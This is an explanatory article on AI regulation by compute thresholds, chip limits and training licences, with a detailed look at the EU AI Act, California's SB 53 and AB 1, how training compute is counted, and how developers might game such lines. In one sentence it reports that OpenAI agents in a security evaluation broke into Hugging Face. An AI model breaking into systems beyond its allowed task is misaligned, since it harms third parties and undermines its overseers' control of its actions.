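# Single-chokepoint AI regulation: compute thresholds, chip limits, energy caps and training licences, and how they are gamed

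## What single-chokepoint rules are and how they can fail

Single-chokepoint regulation governs advanced artificial intelligence through one measurable quantity, such as the amount of computation a company uses to train a model, the speed of the chips a country exports, or the electricity a data centre draws. Some of these rules are already law. Others are proposals, including schemes that would require developers to get permission for each large training run. All of them use the measured quantity as a proxy for something regulators care about but cannot measure well, usually how capable or dangerous an AI system is. The link between the two can weaken for several reasons, some innocent and some criminal.

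### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a developer runs data through the model repeatedly while software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training usually starts with pre-training on an enormous, general collection of text, images or other data. The developer then refines the model for particular uses in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as computing a reply to a user's question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference.

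AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One such calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is then the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Twenty thousand of them at full speed would need about half a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed that level in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,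 Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Four forms of rule

A chokepoint rule is a rule whose reach or force depends on one aggregate quantity. It takes four main forms.

A threshold is a level above which duties begin. A developer may train a model of any size, but above the threshold it must report the model, test it or guard it more closely. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed. A specification limit applies to equipment. Since 2022, for example, the United States has banned the export to China of chips above a stated performance. Under a licence, a developer may not start training until an authority approves, and the authority typically uses a compute figure to decide who needs a licence.

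Legislators can combine these forms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 US bill that would have required registration for models trained with less compute and a permit for models trained with more. Other proposals add a compute ceiling with narrow exceptions.

If a threshold is set at the wrong number, one company does needless paperwork or another goes uninspected. The same mistake with a cap is more serious, because it blocks a harmless model outright or lets a dangerous one go ahead.

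### Why regulators want one number

A large part of the appeal of compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, using the planned model size and amount of data. Tests for dangerous capabilities have to wait until there is a model, and competent testers may disagree about the results.

Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without seeing its data or designs. Large installations are hard to hide because they use so much power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The same paper contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public.

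A compute threshold applies equally to every company and brand of chip, and it spares small actors because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few university laboratories would come near either threshold.

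Training compute is convenient but inaccurate because it is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the risk the rule is meant to address. Compute correlates with loss (the model's average prediction error), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the link between capabilities and risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, with closer tests to determine what a developer must do.

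The researcher Sara Hooker is harsher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the modest role such thresholds play. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. A crude threshold can be worth having if it triggers an inspection, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

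### A line at 100 units

Suppose a country sets testing and reporting requirements for anyone who trains a model with 100 units of compute or more. It picks 100 because, at the time, a model needs about that much to become worryingly good at breaking into computer systems.

Algorithms then improve until the same skill needs only 25 units, a problem called efficiency erosion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the drop from 100 to 25 takes a year and a half. The regulator could lower the threshold to 25, but the duties would then apply to developers using a quarter as much compute, whom the original threshold was meant to exempt.

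Measurement drift is a growing gap between what the regulator counts and what the count was meant to capture. Suppose a developer performs 120 units of work on a model but records 40 of them as something else, such as generating synthetic training data or post-training. The official total is 80, and no duties apply. Whether those 40 units should count is debatable. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, at a time when later refinement usually added around 1 per cent, while the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data. Omitting 1 per cent hardly matters, but if developers shift their effort towards post-training, the same rule will leave out more each year, even if nobody planned it.

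A developer can also use substitution, which means replacing the measured input with one the regulator does not count. For example, it can train with 60 units and have the model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer spends enough on inference, or 1 unit instead of 100 on the invented scale. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measurement, and Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that enhancements after pre-training could let a model skip several generations. But they accepted estimates of gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute, which would bring a model trained with 5 to 20 units level with one trained with 100. Cost limits substitution, because the developer pays for the extra inference every time someone uses the model. It therefore suits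 a narrow, valuable task better than a free service with millions of users. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one, avoids this running cost because somebody else has already paid to train the stronger model.

Some developers stop at 99. Economists call a cluster just below a threshold bunching, and a World Bank blog post gives the example of firms that report earnings just under the level where a tax or a costly regulation starts. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes a kink, where each further unit starts to cost more, from a notch, where the total cost jumps. The line at 100 is a notch because all the duties start at the hundredth unit. A company that had planned 105 units gives up very little by stopping at 99, while one that had planned 300 would have to abandon two-thirds of its run. The cluster should therefore consist of companies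 that had planned to go slightly over the line, leaving a gap just above it. Tax researchers can see such patterns in the records of thousands of firms, but a regulator watching a dozen large developers will find them much harder to tell from chance.

Leakage happens when the regulated activity moves to a place or an actor the rule doesn't cover. For example, engineers can carry out the 120-unit run remotely, on computers in a country without a threshold. Leakage can also happen within a country if the regulator monitors only large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the possibility that developers could spread one dangerous training run across many small sites, each permitted on its own.

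Evasion, finally, is unlawful breach, usually with concealment. The developer performs 120 units that plainly count as training and reports 80, or reports nothing.

According to *The Closing Window*, a training threshold works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Leakage and evasion mostly undermine the first condition, while erosion and substitution undermine the second.

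Dividing these failures by fault is more useful to anyone who has to repair the rule. Erosion is nobody's fault. Heim and Koessler describe it as natural progress rather than circumvention, and inspections and fines will not slow it, so the regulator has to move the line or measure something else. Stopping at 99, buying inference instead of training and choosing a friendlier jurisdiction are normally avoidance, which means lawfully arranging activity so that the rule does not apply. The regulator can respond by widening the definition, making duties rise gradually or reaching an agreement with the neighbouring country. Only evasion, which is unlawful, calls for detection and punishment. Drift is hard to classify because the missing 40 units may reflect an outdated counting rule, a convenient label or a false return, and the reported total is 80 in all three cases.

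### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the idea into four mechanisms, and their starting point is already a regulator with a threshold. The regulator has a goal G that it cannot observe and a proxy M that it can, and it permits only those states of the world in which M is at least some value c. (For a compute cap the inequality turns round.)

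In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for noise. Wasteful training runs will be over-represented among the models furthest above 100 units, so those models will on average be less dangerous than expected from their compute.

The extremal variant concerns values outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship. Early, smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. A regulator who had extrapolated from the smaller versions would have set the wrong threshold.

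In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between compute and capability. Money and talent have increased both. If a government halves a company's compute, the company keeps its talent, so its capability may fall by less than the historical correlation predicts.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, such as the developer who relabels 40 units because the regulator counts them.

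Some of these mechanisms are harder to handle than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional error as the easiest, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy the proxy is can correct for it. A regulator can do something similar by setting the limit somewhat below the level it considers dangerous. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply beyond the familiar range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which pushing the proxy further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. If a low-compute model is only ever slightly more capable than its compute count implies, a compute rule under pressure loses value gradually, but rare and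 enormous exceptions would be much more serious.

### When evasion pays

How far a developer will go depends partly on what it stands to gain. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), declined to take obedience to the law for granted and analysed offending as a choice with costs and benefits. In its simplest form, with G now standing for the gain from breaking the rule, H for the cost of hiding the breach, p for the chance of detection and F for the penalty, evasion pays when

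G > H + p × F.

Suppose the duties at 100 units cost a developer $30 million, concealment costs $5 million, and an offender faces a one-in-ten chance of a $200 million fine. The expected cost of cheating is $25 million, so a company that looks only at averages will cheat. Doubling either the chance of detection or the fine raises that cost to $45 million, and the same company will comply. The two changes are equivalent in this calculation but can differ in practice, because a fine cannot take more than the company has and the company acts on its own guess about the chance of being caught. Lawful avoidance carries no expected fine, so it pays whenever the gain exceeds the cost of rearranging the work.

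G depends heavily on the form of the rule. Under a threshold, an evader saves the cost of the duties, which is $30 million here. Under a cap at 100 units, it gains the full commercial advantage of a model that its law-abiding rivals are forbidden to build. If that advantage were worth $3 billion, with the same cost of hiding and the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to be almost $30 billion to make compliance cheaper.

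## Training-compute thresholds in law

Current training-compute rules in Europe and the United States all set thresholds, mainly at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, above which developers have duties. These duties range from notifying the regulator to undergoing a yearly outside audit.

| Instrument | Compute line (FLOP) | What follows above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model. The developer may contest the classification | Duties in force since August 2025 |
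| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents. Above $500 million revenue: publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
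| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute and revenue lines on the California and New York pattern | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 | Assess risks before internal use and release; report incidents within 24 hours. Above $100 million yearly research spending: evaluators assigned by the state | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
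| Anthropic's federal draft | 10^25, as reported | Outside evaluators check models; the government may ask a court to block one | Leaked October 2026; Anthropic promised to revise it |

### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classify it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, but the classification stands if the Commission is not persuaded.

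Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and attack. The Act describes these duties only broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The Code calls for outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

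The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new Act, powers that no American state regulator has.

### From Biden's order to the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training run, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

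By then California's legislators had reused the figure in a bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of compute to train. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Other critics objected to the fixed number because, as the Carnegie Endowment recounted in July 2025, they feared that without a way to add other measures the bill would eventually cover routine models and miss efficient ones.

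Newsom signed a milder successor a year later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law covers a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. The developer must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

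Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Their model reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. They must send the Office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that have crossed both the compute and revenue thresholds.

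New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An earlier version had a second tier for distilled models, with a lower cost threshold, but the final text uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois borrowed from both states for its own law, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* identifies as the first to require third-party audits. Legislators in California and New York had each included an audit requirement in a draft and then removed it.

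Few models exceed the legal thresholds. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are probably too low, because many developers no longer publish their training compute and outsiders have to infer it.

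### Two proposals for a line at 10^25

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in California, which would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. By the CSIS count, this would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. The bill would also replace the revenue test with a spending test, so that the heaviest duties fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A young company with large investors and few customers could fall under the new test but not the old one.

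Much of the bill concerns what happens after a model crosses the compute threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bauer-Kahan's office complains in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report the attack. The doubt is understandable, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the reporting duty clearer. AB 1 widens the definition of an incident, places state-assigned evaluators inside the large developers, and lets the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

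A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the computing resources developers devote to AI research, White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a confidential draft of a federal AI bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The evidence for the bill's compute threshold is second-hand. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks puts the threshold at 10^25 and objects that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

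According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, comparing it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it.

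### A filter and a finding

Anthropic's draft separates evaluating a model from blocking it, two decisions that people often confuse in arguments about compute. Crossing 10^25 FLOP makes a model subject to evaluation but does not establish that it is dangerous. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

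SB 53 has the same filter and a weaker second stage. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses similar figures for deaths and damage, but the developer assesses the risk against capability thresholds it wrote itself. The law doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model afterwards. The European presumption is closer to a finding, because the law treats the compute figure as evidence of capability until the developer shows otherwise. It leads to more testing and precautions, but the developer can still sell the model.

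A compute threshold can be useful even if it is a crude filter. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of them are dangerous, and a thorough examination costs $1 million per model. Twenty models are above the threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. Examining those twenty would cost $20 million and find four dangerous models, while examining the other 980 would cost $980 million and find one more. If the regulator instead banned every model above the threshold, it would block sixteen harmless models and still miss the fifth dangerous one.

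Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after Newsom's veto, argues that compute thresholds protect small companies. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, the article contends, while a threshold that rises over time limits the expense to a handful of firms that can afford it. It also considers selecting models by number of users or demonstrated impact, but these can be known only after release, and regulators hope to catch dangers before then.

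### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

The example assumes that four of the five dangerous models lie above the line. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) challenges that kind of assumption. Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its performance, predict its average error in guessing text but are much less reliable for predicting particular skills. Better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can improve a model with little or no extra training compute.

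She gave examples of small models overtaking large ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters, and within a year Llama 3 8B outperformed it with 8 billion. This is a little less damaging to compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, because Llama's developers trained it on about four times as much text. Falcon had more than twenty times as many parameters but used only roughly five times as much training compute. A fivefold error within a year is still serious for a law with a fixed threshold.

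Heim and Koessler, who wanted compute only as a first filter, accepted much of this criticism in the same year. Hooker suggested a threshold that moves with the frontier, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, rather than abandoning compute altogether. Their practical recommendations are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. They still disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter misses, which nobody has measured.

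How well a compute threshold works probably depends on whether any model already has the dangerous ability. The Transformer article defends thresholds for "anticipated" risks, those from abilities that no model yet has. The first model to acquire such an ability is likely to be one of the largest, so a threshold set to cover the largest models should catch it. Later models acquire the same ability with less training compute, and the article leaves open whether the threshold should then be lowered. In 2024 this problem could seem distant. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. For software attacks, at least, regulators now have to consider the models that follow the first one, and Hooker's objection is stronger for those models.

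The federal response to Anthropic's Mythos model did not rely on compute. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered a pre-release government review of the most capable models, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. The same month, the government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, because of what the two models could do.

Since 2025, few participants in the debate have defended relying on a compute threshold alone. The Institute for Law & AI still favours thresholds. In an April 2025 commentary on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned after his veto, the institute admitted that nothing usually changes when a model passes "some talismanic number", but argued that governments draw lines through continuous quantities in every other field and that doing so keeps rules proportionate.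 It agreed with the report that the numbers would need updating. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53's limited scope for now, but expects a fixed threshold to become a worse measure of the capability it was meant to capture. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

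In June 2025 a Carnegie Endowment paper proposed a more radical alternative: regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of classifying the models. American regulators supervise banks and insurers in a similar way, and those companies' risky products also change quickly. SB 53's revenue test and AB 1's spending test are partial steps towards this, but both apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. They spare small companies the heavier duties but do nothing about dangerous models trained with little compute, which worried both Newsom and Hooker.

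A law needs another way to cover models that fall below its compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models. Michigan's pending bill uses spending instead of FLOP, covering a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer has spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS suspects that its drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of about $6 million. One draft of California's SB 53 took a weaker approach, allowing the attorney general to recommend extending the law to smaller developers, subject to a vote of the legislature. Yearly official advice on the law's definitions replaced that provision (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The enacted text acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed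 at that time".

### Whether developers have stopped short of a line

There is no public evidence that any developer has sized a model to stay below a FLOP threshold. Nobody has produced an internal document or a whistleblower's account of this, and no published study has found models clustered just below a threshold.

The CSIS count, with around fifteen models in the tenfold range below 10^26 FLOP and three above, is weak evidence that developers deliberately stay under the threshold. One would expect fewer models at higher levels anyway, because each step up costs so much more. Bunching would show as a cluster at, say, 9 × 10^25 with a gap above it. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal such a cluster, since an error of a factor of two would move a model across the line. One of the few exact figures comes from Meta, which reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest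 Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly four times the European threshold and well short of the American one. Meta wrote that it chose the model's size to make the best use of its compute budget.

Developers have also had little reason to stay below the 10^26 threshold. According to SB 53's findings, the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company that kept a model under the threshold would avoid some paperwork but give up a better product. Hiding a run makes even less sense, according to the Transformer article, because it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it. SB 53's penalties, at most $1 million per violation, are small next to such sums, so reputational risk probably deters companies more than the fine does.

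AB 1 would give developers more reason to stay below its threshold. State evaluators inside the company and orders from an emergency office are a heavier burden than a published report, and a threshold of 10^25 is closer to the amount of compute planned by companies that could stop just below it without losing much. California would have trouble detecting this, because developers below the threshold have nothing to file. The European AI Office could detect it more easily, because the AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document their training compute even below 10^25, and the Office can ask to see the figure.

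## How training compute is counted and what the count leaves out

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. Both estimates are simple multiplications, and they usually agree to within a factor of two. Deciding which computation to count is harder, and that decision can put a model above or below a legal threshold.

### Two ways to count

The design method needs the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the formula

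training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta reported. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, based on a more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts.

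The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few specialised parts of its network, and only the parameters used for that token count. If a model uses 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its compute total is a tenth of what it would be if it used them all.

The hardware method ignores the model's design:

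training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the 68 days, but not the utilisation, could only narrow the total to between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^25. That range would be enough here to place the model between the European and American thresholds.

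For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean. A regulator could also compare the two to check for under-reporting. A twofold gap may be innocent, but a tenfold gap would be suspicious. A developer that falsified the inputs to both calculations would still pass. Cloud companies' records could expose the falsification, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand such records.

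Halving the precision of the numbers a chip handles also roughly doubles the operations it can perform per second, yet European regulators count every operation equally. This makes little difference for now, because at the same operation count a model trained at high precision performs only slightly better. BitNet, an experimental design, could cause more trouble because it replaces multiplications with much simpler operations. If operations were weighted by the energy they use, the 6 in the formula would fall to about 0.16, and a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B would come out at about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

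### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act gives only examples of what counts towards the training compute total. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission supplied the detail in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*.

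The guidelines first use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the Act was not meant to cover the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profit groups had trained for research.

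For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They estimate the total before pre-training starts and keep track of it afterwards, because their later fine-tuning adds to it. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could acceptably report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25 and was therefore over the threshold.

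The Commission's list of what counts differs in places from the one its outside experts proposed.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could learn from the same data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Left out | Left out |
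| Training the larger model used in distillation | Left out | Left out |
| Training a separate reward model | Left out | Left out, unless the two models train each other |
| Training several models that are then merged into one | Added together | Added together, counting any shared starting model once |
| Building a mixture-of-experts from existing models | Added together | Only the largest counts |
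| Abandoned experiments | Left out | Left out |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't count the computation behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. Making the data public therefore removes that computation from the developer's total.

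To decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data, Erben and colleagues ask whether the data would be useful for training a different model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. They would count both steps, because the moves were suited to the program's ability at that moment and would have taught another program much less. They would not count the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic text, because any model can learn from it, though they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests it should be counted.

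The Commission and the experts disagree on how to count compute for combined models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule, but the experts would record 10^25. They reason that joining models does not necessarily create new abilities, but concede that developers could hide compute this way. They would revisit their approach if any developer did so.

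The experts warn that each definition rewards designs that satisfy its wording but not its purpose. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared.

### The one-third rule

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third as much compute as training the original did. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

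For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without becoming the provider, although that much compute would create a presumption of systemic risk for a new model. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the limit corresponds to about $9 million of chip time. If the company could neither find nor estimate the original figure, the limit would be one-third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta has published its total, so the higher limit applies.

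Actual modifications can use far less compute than the one-third limit. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, turned the same Llama model into one called Tülu. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of this work, training the model to produce useful answers rather than less useful ones, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The limit is roughly 25,000 times higher. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

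DeepSeek-R1 is a more troubling comparison. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, used about a fifth as much compute to train an R1 model to reason as it had used for pre-training. One version, R1-Zero, rose from 10 to 71 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. If another company had done this work on DeepSeek's original model, its compute would have stayed below the one-third threshold. A company that checked only that fraction would conclude that it had no duties, but the Commission could still intervene, because the fraction is only an indicator of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

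### How the count has drifted from capability

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and using more pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model. Newer methods have since weakened that relationship, according to a joint 2025 analysis by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

The first was reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems that take many steps. The analysis compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, with o1 set to its highest level of effort. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. On the hardest section of MATH, a mathematics test, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. According to the analysis, the same amount of further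 pre-training would probably have changed the scores very little.

This comparison is weaker than it looks from the scores. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and the compute figures are outside estimates. The o1 model also spends longer on each question, so part of the improvement comes from inference. Even so, a training-compute total counts every operation equally. If a developer added a tenth to Llama 3.1 405B's total for reasoning training, the total would rise only from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 4.2 × 10^25 operations, however much the model improved.

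In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At tenfold every five months, reasoning training that started with a tenth as much compute as pre-training would catch up in about seven months. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training occupies most of a developer's chips. By then, however, two models with the same total compute could have very different splits between pre-training and reasoning training.

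Distillation causes a different problem because much of the useful computation happened in another model. The small "student" model often copies the probabilities that its larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token that appears in ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta similarly used a larger model, Behemoth, to train smaller Llama 4 models.

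Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the student took 5 × 10^24. The student's total is half the European threshold because it excludes the teacher's training. Including that training would be no better, because ten students of one teacher would each have the full 5 × 10^25 added to their totals, however little they had learned. Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability came from computation spent on its teacher.

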